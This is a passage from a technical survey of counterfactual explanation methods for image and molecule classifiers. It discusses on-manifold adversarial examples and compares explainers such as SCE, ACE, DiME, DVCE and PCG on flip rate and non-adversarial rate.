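*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) describes another way a small change can have a large effect. A network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so a change in an unlucky direction can grow exponentially. If each of 20 layers stretches it by a factor of 1.2, the change ends up 38 times as large. Elliott and colleagues expect this to matter less on the manifold, because a well-trained classifier should be as smooth there as the true labels are. But the multiplication doesn't depend on whether a direction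 is realistic, so any protection has to come from training.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the manifold in a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. They trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits, used its decoder to generate a new dataset, and trained classifiers on the generated images, which have 1,024 pixels but vary in only 10 dimensions. They used the same ratio as Peng and colleagues. For a random direction, it would be about 0.1 here. The ratio averaged 0.31 for an ordinary classifier and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one.

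The score also changed during training, rising quickly from the random level in the first steps and then declining as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this decline. Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier that makes no test errors can have a gradient that lies entirely along the manifold for almost half the inputs and is perpendicular to it for almost all the rest.

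In their user study, participants saw the two parts of a gradient-based explanation, one along the manifold and one perpendicular to it, and chose the more structured picture. In 600 comparisons, they chose the part along the manifold 580 times and never chose the perpendicular part. But Bordt and colleagues note that even a random direction along the manifold looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the model. The structure can therefore come entirely from the generator, so using a generator doesn't guarantee that an explanation is meaningful.

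The fraction of the gradient along the manifold describes the gradient at one point, not how it changes nearby. A gradient could lie entirely along the manifold and still point towards lighter hair in one portrait and a darker cheek in the next. The measurements by Bordt and colleagues therefore support removing the off-manifold part, but they don't show that the remaining part is stable.

### Predictive features that people do not notice

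Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some changes look adversarial only because people cannot see what the model is using. Shamir and colleagues describe a simplified, two-class version of the paper's central experiment. A network is trained to distinguish cats from guacamole, and each training image is then altered very slightly until the network assigns it to the other class. A new network is trained on only the altered images, with the wrong labels the first network gave them, so every picture that looks like a cat is labelled "guacamole" and vice versa.

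When tested on ordinary, unaltered images, the new network labelled a significant fraction of the cats as cats. If it had learned only from the visible content of its training images, it would probably have got nearly everything wrong, so Ilyas and colleagues conclude that it learned from the faint alterations. These must then contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to predict their class. They call such patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change is enough to reverse them.

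Suppose most of the blond portraits in a dataset come from a camera that leaves a faint grain. A classifier may learn to use the grain, and adding it to a portrait of a brown-haired man might then flip the decision to "blond". If adding the grain has the same effect on most portraits, it is a genuine change, even though the true label stays the same. The grain differs from the beard only in that people can't see it.

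If this account is right, classifiers should be sensitive to changes both on and off the manifold. A pattern that helps to classify unaltered photographs must vary among them, so at least some of the variation lies along the manifold. An attack can also exaggerate the pattern or place it where it would never naturally occur, moving the image off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues instead associate non-robust features with directions off the manifold, but their manifold comes from an autoencoder, which discards fine detail. Camera grain, for example, may be part of every real photograph and still count as off-manifold because the autoencoder cannot reproduce it. A counterfactual explainer that also cannot reproduce grain would never reveal that the classifier uses it.

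However, non-robust features do not explain pockets. They explain why a small change can produce a steep response, but a feature that the model uses broadly should have a similar effect on many images, and adding a little more of it should not undo that effect.

Shamir and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation of the experiment that needs no special features. In it, the attack pushes the cats a short way down through the first network's boundary and the guacamole a short way up. The second network learns to put its boundary just above the lowered cats and just below the raised guacamole, which is almost exactly where the first boundary was. The original cats are therefore on the "cat" side again. Shamir and colleagues say the two explanations need not conflict, but the explanations differ on what adversarial training does. If non-robust features are the cause, adversarial training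 should make a network use different features. In the geometric account, it leaves the boundary much the same, with deeper dimples.

### Too little data and training on averages

Pockets along the manifold can survive training because training images rarely fall inside them. Suppose a pocket contains one in every million realistic images. With 50,000 training images, the chance that at least one falls inside it is about 5%. It would take about three million images to raise that chance to 95%. Ordinary training provides no images off the manifold. If a lack of data causes irregularities, they should therefore occur both on and off the manifold, but become less common along it as the dataset grows. The experiments by Stutz and colleagues with larger training sets fit this prediction.

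Even with unlimited data, removing the pocket would barely lower the average loss. If each image in the pocket has a loss of 5, the pocket adds only 0.000005 to the average, and a slight improvement on common images easily outweighs that. The network that started with a perfect boundary on the concentric spheres acquired its errors this way.

Missing data can explain why a pocket persists through training, but not how it forms. Between the training images, the classifier's score depends on the architecture and the random starting weights, so shattered gradients and scarce data may both contribute to pockets. If so, two networks trained on the same images should often have pockets in different places, even though both learn the broad features that the data support.

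## Benchmarks of image explainers with and without a smoothed classifier

If two networks learn the same broad features but have pockets in different places, the second network can help expose misleading counterfactuals for the first. If lightening the hair in a portrait flips the first network's decision, it should usually flip the second's too, whereas a change that exploits a pocket in the first usually should not. Bender and colleagues used this idea to compare four image explainers. All four use a generative model to keep the changed image realistic, but only their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), also smooths the classifier. SCE did much better on most datasets, although part of its lead may come from how the test works.

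### Explainers that filter the search through a generator

Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, Dombrowski and colleagues' method, searches the latent space of a normalizing flow. The flow is invertible, so every photograph has an exact latent code and the search can start from the photograph itself. However, Zeid and Bender note that normalizing flows do not scale well to high-resolution images. Many later explainers use diffusion models instead.

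DiME (2022) adds noise to the photograph once and then removes it step by step, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the target class. The classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. Whenever DiME needs a gradient, it runs all the remaining denoising steps to get a clean image. With 50 steps, this takes about 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 denoising operations for one counterfactual.

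FastDiME, a later variant, estimates the clean image in a single operation. A diffusion model mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε according to

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The network predicts the noise, so FastDiME can put the prediction ε̂ into the formula and solve for the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

In a timing test by Zeid and Bender, FastDiME took 1.8 seconds per portrait and DiME took 27. But FastDiME's estimate is cruder, and Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *FiRe* that its errors can make the classifier's gradient unstable.

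The developers of DiME took a different approach in their next method, ACE. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), start from an ordinary adversarial attack. Let F(x′) be the image that results from adding a little noise to x′ and removing it with a diffusion model. ACE uses 50 steps of a standard attack to minimise

loss(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ d(x′, x)

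F removes most of the faint pixel noise that would fool the classifier directly, so the attack must use changes that remain after denoising. In effect, F makes the classifier more robust without changing its weights. In a second stage, ACE marks the regions that changed most and restores the rest of the photograph with RePaint, a method for filling in parts of an image.

Jeanneret and colleagues evaluated ACE by its flip rate, its realism, its closeness to the original and similar measures, none of which involves a second model trained to imitate the classifier. However, one of their results suggests that some flips depend on details of the diffusion model used as a filter. To save time, the search skips most of the denoising steps. When they passed the unfinished smile counterfactuals through the same diffusion model without skipping any steps, the share that flipped the classifier fell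 from 99.8% to 93.4%. They had expected a drop because the search had used the shortened filter.

Jeanneret and colleagues also tested two of their explanations on real people. The counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treated frowning as a sign of age and high cheekbones as a sign of smiling. When they photographed someone with and without a frown, the predicted age group changed. The classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. They call high cheekbones a "realistic adversarial feature". The flip is adversarial when judged by the true label, but it is a genuine change if the classifier responds to cheekbones in many faces. This check is valuable because real photographs cannot contain a generator's artefacts, but it covered very few people.

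*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* goes further and presents the attack itself as the explanation. Its "counterfactual attack" is the gradient search in latent space described earlier. On this view, an adversarial example on the data manifold is a counterfactual explanation and needs no further test. But the procedure does not check how the score behaves beyond the point where the search stops, so it cannot distinguish a genuine change from a pocket.

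### How the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer works

SCE first trains a surrogate model that imitates the classifier but has a smoother response. Bender and colleagues consider smoothing the classifier's gradient directly too computationally demanding.

Several parts of the surrogate's training and architecture encourage smoothness. Adversarial training penalises it for changing its output under small perturbations. MixUp blends pairs of training images together with their labels, so an image made of 70% of a blond portrait and 30% of a brown-haired one gets the label "70% blond". The surrogate's output should then change steadily from one image to the other, which makes a narrow pocket between them less likely. Label smoothing makes the training labels slightly uncertain. With two classes and a strength of 0.1, the target for a blond portrait becomes 95% "blond" and 5% "not blond", which discourages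 extreme scores and the steep gradients that come with them. The surrogate also uses units that combine LeakyReLU, which never switches off completely, with Softplus, which rounds off the kink in an ordinary ReLU.

The search for a counterfactual then repeats the same cycle. SCE adds noise ε to the current image z, runs the denoising steps d of a diffusion model, and computes the score of the surrogate f̂ on the result. It passes the gradient back through the denoising steps, which suppresses changes that do not fit the manifold, and moves the image a small step of size γ:

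z ← z − γ ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε)

Next, RePaint restores the parts of the image that should stay the same. ACE does this only once, after the search has finished, which may damage an otherwise good counterfactual. SCE does it in every cycle, so the search takes the restored regions into account. Finally, SCE checks the original classifier and stops if that classifier's score has fallen below a threshold. The surrogate therefore determines the search direction, but every successful counterfactual changes the original classifier's prediction.

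SCE finds a second explanation for the same image by ruling out the changes it has already used. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removed the bow tie, the second has to keep the bow tie, and the preference for small edits makes the search change only the hat or only the background. Bender and colleagues generated one or two counterfactuals per image, then grouped similar changes across the dataset and ranked the groups by the size of their average change.

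SCE found two counterfactuals that changed the classifier's decision for one smiling face. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black but left the smile unchanged. A viewer can't tell from the second picture whether the classifier responds to dark outlines in general or only in this portrait.

### Flip rate, non-adversarial rate and dominant rate

To distinguish these possibilities, Bender and colleagues trained another imitation of the classifier from different random starting weights. It does not guide the search, and it will be called the check model here. They report two rates:

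flip rate = flips of the classifier / attempts

NA = flips that also flip the check model / flips of the classifier

Suppose an explainer tries 100 portraits and flips the classifier's prediction on 80 of them, and the check model's prediction also changes on 60 of those 80. The flip rate is 80% and the non-adversarial rate (NA) is 75%. Their product, 60%, is the share of all attempts that succeeded on both models. An explainer that succeeds on only a few easy images can have a high NA, so neither rate is informative alone.

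A third measure, the dominant rate, applies to datasets with two competing features, such as the brightness of a small square and the brightness of its background. Bender and colleagues decide which feature is dominant, for example because it covers more pixels. They then divide the share of counterfactuals that change this feature by the share of images in which it actually dominates. If the background dominates in 80% of images and changes in 40% of the counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 50%.

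### Results on six combinations of data and classifier

Five of the six classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, which have skip connections, and one was a vision transformer. Some classifiers labelled celebrity portraits as smiling or not, or as blond or not. In one modified set, a small copyright tag in the corner correlated with smiling. Others labelled the images of squares and the tissue images from two hospitals (Camelyon17) described earlier. Each cell gives NA, with the flip rate in brackets.

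| Data and classifier | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet | 92.6% (81%) | 98.0% (99%) | 91.0% (100%) | 78.0% (100%) |
| Blond, ResNet | 97.8% (91%) | 80.4% (51%) | 64.1% (92%) | 52.3% (75%) |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet | 100% (94%) | 55.9% (34%) | 12.4% (88.5%) | 14.8% (57.5%) |
| Smiling with tag, transformer | 63.9% (66.5%) | 54.6% (59%) | 15.6% (90%) | 10.7% (75%) |
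| Square, ResNet | 96.1% (100%) | 100% (3.4%) | 28.4% (31.9%) | 36.7% (24%) |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | 100% (53%) | 29.2% (56.5%) | 44.6% (93%) | 60.0% (77.5%) |

Bender and colleagues count SCE as best on NA in five of the six rows. That count is fair only if we ignore ACE's 100% on the squares, which was calculated from the 3.4% of attempts that flipped the classifier.

On the blond portraits, 89% of SCE's attempts flipped both models, compared with 59% for DiME, 41% for ACE and 39% for FastDiME. On Camelyon17, SCE's NA is perfect, but its lead by this measure is much smaller, at 53% against 46.5% for FastDiME. On the ordinary smiling portraits, SCE comes last, with 75% against 97% for ACE, because it failed to flip the classifier on almost a fifth of them.

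The difference between the smile and hair-colour tasks fits the argument about minimal searches. A search ends in a pocket only if the pocket is nearer than the genuine change. Removing a smile requires altering only the area around the mouth, but changing hair colour requires altering many more pixels, which leaves more room for a nearer pocket. From the smile task to the hair-colour task, ACE's NA falls from 98.0% to 80.4%, DiME's from 91.0% to 64.1%, and FastDiME's from 78.0% to 52.3%, while SCE's rises slightly. Bender and colleagues observe that many of ACE's flips on the harder tasks are hard to distinguish from the original pictures.

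SCE did less well on the transformer than on the ResNet. On the tagged portraits, its NA fell from 100% to 63.9%, so more than a third of its flips failed on the check model despite the smoothing.

The dominant rate and NA sometimes diverge. On the tagged portraits with the ResNet, FastDiME had the best dominant rate, 86.6%, but only 14.8% of its flips carried over to the check model. On Camelyon17, SCE and FastDiME had nearly equal dominant rates, 64.8% and 64.5%, but very different NAs. An explainer can apparently change the expected feature even when another change causes the flip, as in the portrait where the hair became lighter but a darker cheek changed the decision.

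### Removing one part of SCE at a time

Bender and colleagues switched off each part of SCE in turn and repeated the experiment on the squares to see what that part contributes.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | NA | Dominant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% |
| Without projection onto the manifold | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Without restoring unchanged regions | 100% | 93.6% | 25.8% |
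| Without locks | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% |

Without the diffusion model, more than half of the remaining flips failed on the check model, even though the smoothed surrogate still guided the search. Smoothing evidently does not remove the need to keep the image realistic. The result also means that changes off the manifold can lower NA, so a low NA alone is not enough to establish that there is a pocket among realistic images.

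The version without smoothing produced too few counterfactuals to be a good test of the argument about pockets. Its NA of 50% was calculated from only 2% of the attempts and is too uncertain to interpret. If pockets had trapped the search as the argument predicts, it should have flipped the classifier often and failed on the check model. Instead it seems to have got stuck before reaching the boundary. Bender and colleagues attribute the similar failures of the other explainers on this dataset to local minima and to plateaus, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The experiment shows that smoothing helps the search reach a flip, but not that the unsmoothed search would have found adversarial examples.

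The dominant rate was far lower without the restoring step. This was unexpected because a preference for small edits might be expected to favour the square over the much larger background, a bias that Bender and colleagues designed the dataset partly to detect. NA barely changed without the step, so the check model did not detect that the counterfactuals now mostly left the dominant feature alone.

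### Changing only the source of the gradient

Zeid and Bender ran a cleaner experiment with SCE-LITE-HQ, a faster method related to SCE. Instead of training a diffusion model for each dataset, it searches the latent spaces of existing image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 for portraits. It keeps the smoothed surrogate and estimates the clean image in one operation, as FastDiME does. In their timing test, it took 0.66 seconds per portrait, compared with 32 for SCE.

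They then generated counterfactuals for the blond classifier, changing only the gradient. They tried the classifier's plain gradient, the surrogate's gradient, SmoothGrad, its faster relative SmoothDiff, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the photograph. The counts in the table are reconstructed from the published percentages, which are consistent with a test on 100 portraits.

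| Gradient | Flips of the classifier | Flips of both models | NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 | 28 | 44.4% |
| SmoothDiff | 67 | 35 | 52.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 65 | 36 | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 70 | 56 | 80.0% |
| Smoothed surrogate | 83 | 72 | 86.7% |

This time the search with the plain gradient flipped the classifier on nearly two thirds of the portraits, but most of those changes did not flip the check model. With the surrogate's gradient, the search flipped the classifier on more portraits, and a larger share of the changes also flipped the check model. This is the best evidence in these benchmarks that an explainer with a good generator can still return flips that work on only one network, and that a smoother gradient makes them less common.

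The surrogate's advantage over SmoothGrad is less certain, because with so few flips, chance could easily produce a difference of six or seven percentage points in NA. The gap between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient is much too large to be due to chance. But SmoothDiff, which approximates the same kind of average as SmoothGrad, improved NA only a little, so the benefit depends on the smoothing method. Multiplying integrated gradients by either smoothed gradient made NA worse than with the plain gradient.

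Zeid and Bender reran the older explainers in their main comparison. On the blond portraits, SCE reached an NA of 100% and SCE-LITE-HQ 86.7%, while ACE, DiME and FastDiME scored between 62% and 74%. The broad pattern from the first benchmark held, but some results changed considerably. FastDiME's NA on Camelyon17 fell from 60.0% to 36.0%, which put it behind DiME instead of ahead. Zeid and Bender had reimplemented the explainers and tuned their settings, so differences of this size can come from implementation choices. SCE-LITE-HQ scored 75.8% on Camelyon17, below the 95.3% scored by SCE, whose generator had been trained for the task.

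On portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, SCE-LITE-HQ changed the eye colour to flip the blond classifier's prediction. Zeid and Bender conclude that the classifier had learned the correlation between blue eyes and blond hair. FastDiME missed this flaw because it had to work at a lower resolution. If Zeid and Bender are right, the change is genuine in the sense used here, although it doesn't alter the true hair colour.

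### Other reasons for a high or low NA

The check model closely resembles the surrogate that guides SCE, because both imitate the same classifier and Zeid and Bender explicitly train them in a similar way. A counterfactual that follows the gradient of one smoothed model is therefore likely to flip the other's prediction, whether or not the models represent the original classifier well. ACE, DiME and FastDiME don't have this advantage. SCE also gains in the comparison by ignoring narrow rules that smoothing removes from both models, such as the subsidised loan scheme in the earlier example.

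SmoothGrad takes its gradients from the original classifier, without a second network, and still raised NA from 44.4% to 80.0%. The check model's resemblance to the guide therefore can't explain the whole improvement. But the check model is still smooth, so it may favour any search that follows broad slopes.

NA also depends on how far past the boundary a counterfactual goes. Suppose the classifier switches to "blond" once the hair is 7 units lighter, but its imitation switches at 7.3. A counterfactual with hair 7.1 units lighter changes the right feature but still counts as adversarial, while one with hair 8 units lighter does not. An explainer can therefore improve its NA by making larger changes. Zeid and Bender remark that SCE "overshoots" on their blond examples while other methods "undershoot", so larger changes may account for some of its lead. Their sparsity measure cannot show whether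 they do, because it compares the average change across attributes with the largest one and stays the same if every change doubles.

The dominant rate also has problems. A feature's size is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses it. The copyright tag covers few pixels, but Bender and colleagues describe it as a very available feature because it looks much the same and appears in the same place every time. If size alone determined the dominant feature, an explainer would score badly for correctly showing that a classifier relies on the tag.

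The dominant rate also doesn't measure whether an explainer changed the right feature in each image. Suppose the background decides 80 of 100 images and the square decides the other 20. An explainer that changed the background in all 20 images where the square matters, and in only 60 of the other 80, would change the wrong feature in 40 images. It would still have a perfect dominant rate, because it changed the background 80 times. SCE's 103.9% on the squares means that it changed the background slightly more often than the background dominated, so a score above 100% doesn't indicate extra accuracy.

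The most serious uncertainty is about changes the generator fails to filter out. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* gives a simple example in which a normalizing flow represents a hole in the data poorly, so a search in its latent space can pass through a region with no data. Jeanneret and colleagues also found unrealistic artefacts in the images ACE produces before its final stage.

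This problem affects even the experiment that changed only the gradient. The plain gradient probably contains more fine noise than a smoothed one, and some of that noise may pass through the generator. Smoothing could then raise NA by removing off-manifold noise, without affecting any pockets on the manifold. The squares dataset could help separate the two explanations, because four numbers describe each image completely. A search that changed only those numbers could not leave the manifold, and it could be run with both the plain gradient and a smoothed one. Bender and colleagues used a diffusion model for this dataset too, so their results do not settle the question.

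### Two explainers from 2026

Chemical rules exclude many molecular structures, so they provide a partial check on realism. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) apply the argument about on-manifold adversarial examples to graph classifiers, representing a molecule's atoms as nodes and its bonds as links. They also test for such examples, using NA and the share of all attempts that flip both the classifier and a separately trained imitation of it.

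The GDCE-I explainer trains a diffusion model on molecules labelled with the classifier's own predictions. To explain a decision, it records the random choices that would reproduce the original molecule during denoising, then repeats them while steering towards the other class. Atoms and bonds change only where the steering is strong enough to override the recorded choices. GDCE-I starts with little noise and increases it until the classifier's decision flips.

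On a dataset of chemicals that may cause mutations in bacteria, GDCE-I flipped 97.0% of the decisions, and 91.3% of those flips carried over to the imitation. XPlore, which follows the classifier's gradient without a generative model, flipped 92.2% with an NA of 63.5%. GDCE-I therefore achieved a high NA without SCE's smoothed surrogate. However, GDCE-I's diffusion model also learned from the classifier's predictions and may have smoothed over irregularities, so the result doesn't show that smoothing is unnecessary.

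The flip rate matters here too. On another dataset, where the classifier detected benzene rings, the explainer D4Explainer had a perfect NA but flipped only 29% of the decisions. GDCE-I had a slightly lower NA, 96.6%, but flipped 88.8% of them.

A high NA does not guarantee realism, because a classifier and its imitation can evidently respond in the same way to a structure that cannot exist. On the same dataset, an explainer called CF², which can only delete bonds, reached an NA of 97.2%, yet none of its counterfactuals passed an automated check for valid molecules. The check is strict, and about 11% of the unaltered molecules also fail it, but that does not come close to explaining a pass rate of zero.

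Bechtoldt and Bender also varied how strongly GDCE-I steers towards the target class. At the highest of three settings, it flipped 99.8% of the decisions, up from 74.0% at the lowest, and changed fewer bonds. But NA fell from 94.4% to about 90% (their table gives 89.6% and their text 87.9%), and the share of successful flips that were valid molecules fell from 85.2% to 77.6%. They conclude that stronger steering pushes the molecules off the manifold. If so, some flips that failed on the imitation came from unrealistic molecules, not from pockets among realistic ones. The size of the drop in NA is uncertain because NA at the lowest setting had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points across runs.

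Zeng and colleagues do not test for flips that occur in only one network. Their explainer, FiRe, mixes a photograph with a fixed amount of noise and repeatedly adjusts the noisy version, while another network predicts the clean image that the classifier sees. FiRe stops once the classifier assigns the target class a probability of at least 85%. This margin would get the search past a shallow adversarial pocket but not a deep one. FiRe uses SmoothGrad only to choose which part of the image to edit, and takes the direction of the edit from the classifier's unsmoothed gradient.

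FiRe flipped at least 99.9% of the decisions on all five of its portrait and chest X-ray tasks. Its images were also the most realistic by the usual automated measures. When Zeng and colleagues turned off early stopping on one of the portrait tasks, the classifier's output moved further towards the target class, but the images became less realistic and changed more unrelated attributes. They therefore prefer the earliest sufficient change. Neither realism nor flip rate measures how many of these changes would also change a second model's decision. On the tagged portraits in the first benchmark, DiME flipped 88.5% of the decisions, but only about one flip in eight also changed the check model's prediction.

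## Experiments that guide the search with robust features or human concepts

The surrogate in the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer approximates the classifier it helps to explain. Other explainers guide the search with a separately trained network, usually a robust classifier, that has learned which changes to an image matter. They leave the original classifier unchanged but restrict the directions in which the search can move. The resulting images are easier to recognise, but they may reflect the guiding network instead of the original classifier.

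The idea grew out of work on classifiers that were themselves robust. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) called robustness a requirement for counterfactuals made by changing pixels directly. Requiring robustness leaves out most of the classifiers people want explained, because robust classifiers tend to be less accurate and few people use them in practice.

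### Cone projection

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) used a robust classifier to help explain ordinary ones. Its method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model and, like FastDiME, estimates the clean image at each step. It then moves the picture towards the target class while keeping it close to the original photograph. When only an ordinary classifier guided the process, the photographs hardly changed, and the small changes resembled adversarial examples. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the noisy gradients of such classifiers.

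DVCE therefore computes two gradients for the target class, v from the classifier being explained and w from a robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it follows the direction closest to w that is still within 30° of v:

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. The directions within 30° of v form a cone, which gives the method its name. A small enough step along u still raises the original classifier's score for the target class, because u is less than 90° from v.

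In the earlier portrait, the gradient of the "blond" score was (1, 5, 40) for lighter hair, a darker cheek and faint noise. If the robust classifier responds only to hair, its gradient is (1, 0, 0), and the projected direction is about (0.52, 0.11, 0.85). If the diffusion model then removes the noise, the main visible change is lighter hair, whereas the original gradient was five times larger for the cheek than for the hair.

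If the classifier did not use hair at all, its gradient would be (0, 5, 40) and the projected direction would be about (0.50, 0.11, 0.86), almost the same as before. The picture would again show lighter hair, even though the only visible change that affects this classifier is the darker cheek.

The choice of angle also suggests that the robust classifier supplies much of what people recognise in the images. According to an appendix of *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, cones of 15° or less often produced no recognisable features of the target class, while cones of 30° or more produced them in every example shown. Augustin and colleagues chose 30° to stay as close as possible to the classifier being explained.

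In a 20-person study, participants judged DVCE's changes meaningful in 62.0% of images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two other methods. But one of those methods works only on robust classifiers, so the study used a robust classifier and ran DVCE without the cone projection. The result therefore supports only the other parts of DVCE.

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, report that the robust classifier confounded DVCE's counterfactuals. For each patch of the image's latent code, their method, LDCE, compares the classifier's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would move to produce the target class, and sets the gradient to zero if the angle between them is too wide. Unlike the cone projection, this filter adds no direction of its own, but it can still hide a feature the classifier relies on. For example, if the diffusion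 model does not associate blond hair with a clean-shaven chin, LDCE may block the removal of a beard even when the beard determines the classifier's label.

Farid and colleagues also tried a plain gradient search in the latent space of an autoencoder, without a diffusion model. This search produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes, so a latent space that can reproduce fine detail evidently does not prevent such changes.

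### A distance measured in robust features

In Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), Zaher and colleagues measure distance with a robust network and take the gradient towards the target class from the classifier being explained. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface.

Let hₖ(x) be the activations of the k-th chosen layer of the robust network for an image x. PCG gives a small change δ to that image the squared length

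δᵀ G_R(x) δ = Σₖ wₖ ‖Jₖ(x) δ‖²

where Jₖ is the layer's Jacobian, so Jₖδ is the resulting change in its activations. The weight wₖ is one divided by the number of activations in the layer, which stops large layers from dominating. By default, PCG uses layers from the whole depth of a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training on ImageNet.

The search itself takes place in the latent space of a GAN, so PCG also needs a length for latent steps. The generator g turns a small latent step ζ into the image change J_g ζ. Substituting this for δ gives the "pullback" of the metric to latent space:

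G_Z(z) = J_gᵀ G_R(g(z)) J_g

A latent step is now as long as the change it causes in the robust network, however the generator scales its coordinates.

PCG represents the route from the original to the counterfactual by T + 1 latent points, z₀ to z_T, and computes the path's energy:

E = (T/2) Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

Low energy requires a short path with even steps. For a distance of 10, the squares of two steps of 5 add up to 50, while the squares of steps of 9 and 1 add up to 82.

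To explain why a classifier labels a photograph "cat" and not "dog", PCG starts with a straight latent path from the cat to a real photograph of a dog. In the first phase, it fixes both ends and moves the points between them to lower the energy. In the second phase, it releases the dog's end of the path and minimises

E + λ · loss(f(g(z_T)), y′)

The energy pulls the endpoint back towards the cat, while the classification loss keeps it in the class "dog". The result is sensitive to the balance between them. With λ fixed at 0.0001, only 37% of the endpoints still had the target label after 300 steps. Starting at that value and multiplying λ by five every 50 steps raised the share to 95%.

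At regular intervals, PCG also checks which points on the path the classifier already labels "dog" and picks the one closest to the original. It makes this point the new endpoint and fills in the shorter path with new points.

Most searches start at the original image and stop at the first point where the classifier's label flips. PCG starts from real members of the target class, so it is less likely to stop in a pocket near the original, but the periodic shortening of its path can still lead it into one. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the classifier switched to "blond" in a pocket between t = 0.088 and t = 0.113, and then permanently at t = 0.5. If PCG has moved its endpoint back to just above t = 0.5, then with T = 10 and even spacing, the points on its path are about 0.05 apart. One of them lands near t = 0.10, inside the pocket, and PCG would choose it as the new endpoint. The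 robust distance does not prevent this, because the change in hair colour is real and only the classifier's response to it is irregular.

Zaher and colleagues say that their metric penalises brittle directions, in which tiny changes can fool an ordinary classifier. For faint noise, the formula seems to imply the opposite. Adversarial training makes a network respond little to such noise, so Jₖδ is small and the metric barely penalises the change. The generator probably excludes some of this noise, and starting from a real image of a dog may exclude much of the rest.

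### Results on animal photographs

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other latent searches on AFHQ, a dataset of cats, dogs and wild animals. REVISE minimises pixel distance plus a classification loss, while VSGD minimises only the classification loss. RSGD, adapted from *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a pullback metric computed from pixels, so the search takes smaller steps along latent coordinates that strongly affect the image. RSGD-C instead computes the metric from features of the classifier being explained.

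| Method | Flip rate | Pixel distance | Robust distance | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 0.73 | 2.70 | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | 1.49 | 2.90 | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 1.32 | 1.85 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 1.45 | 1.75 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 1.14 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

The flip rates are nearly the same, so they cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones. REVISE even scores better on pixel distance, which it minimises directly. Pixel distance adds up differences in brightness regardless of what they depict, so many scattered changes can produce a smaller distance than one change to the shape of an ear.

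The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the averages and spreads of the features a network computes for the counterfactuals and for real images of the target class. A lower value means the two sets are more alike. But the usual network is not robust, so fragile patterns that fool classifiers can also improve the score. Robust FID uses an adversarially trained network instead. REVISE's ordinary FID is about twice PCG's, but its robust FID is more than five times PCG's.

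The semantic margin checks whether a counterfactual resembles real members of the target class:

m = d_other − d_target

For a cat changed into a "dog", d_target is the average distance to the 16 most similar dogs in the training data, and d_other is the average distance to the 16 most similar animals of other classes. Both distances are measured in the features of a robust network. REVISE's margin was negative, so its pictures generally remained closer to other classes than to the one the classifier now assigned. RSGD's pictures were about equally close to the assigned class and to other classes. Zaher and colleagues judged many of the RSGD and RSGD-C examples they looked at to be on-manifold adversarial examples.

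Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, give a starker example of how standard measures can mislead. They compared their explainer for video classifiers, BTTF, with an ordinary adversarial attack on a classifier of facial emotions. The attack flipped every decision and had an FID of 0.68, while BTTF flipped 99% and had an FID of 19.03. The attack only added meaningless noise, but it also scored better on every other measure they reported, because an almost unchanged video looks realistic and close to the original.

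PCG's advantage in the table is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the robust metric. PCG started from a real image of the target class, while all the other methods started from the original image. This probably improves both PCG's FID and its semantic margin. Running PCG with an ordinary network's features, or starting REVISE from the same target image, would separate the effect of the metric from that of the starting point. Zaher and colleagues did show that the choice of target image matters little. When they repeated each search from 15 different target images, the results for cats changed into dogs differed from one another only about a fifth as much as two random photographs of dogs do.

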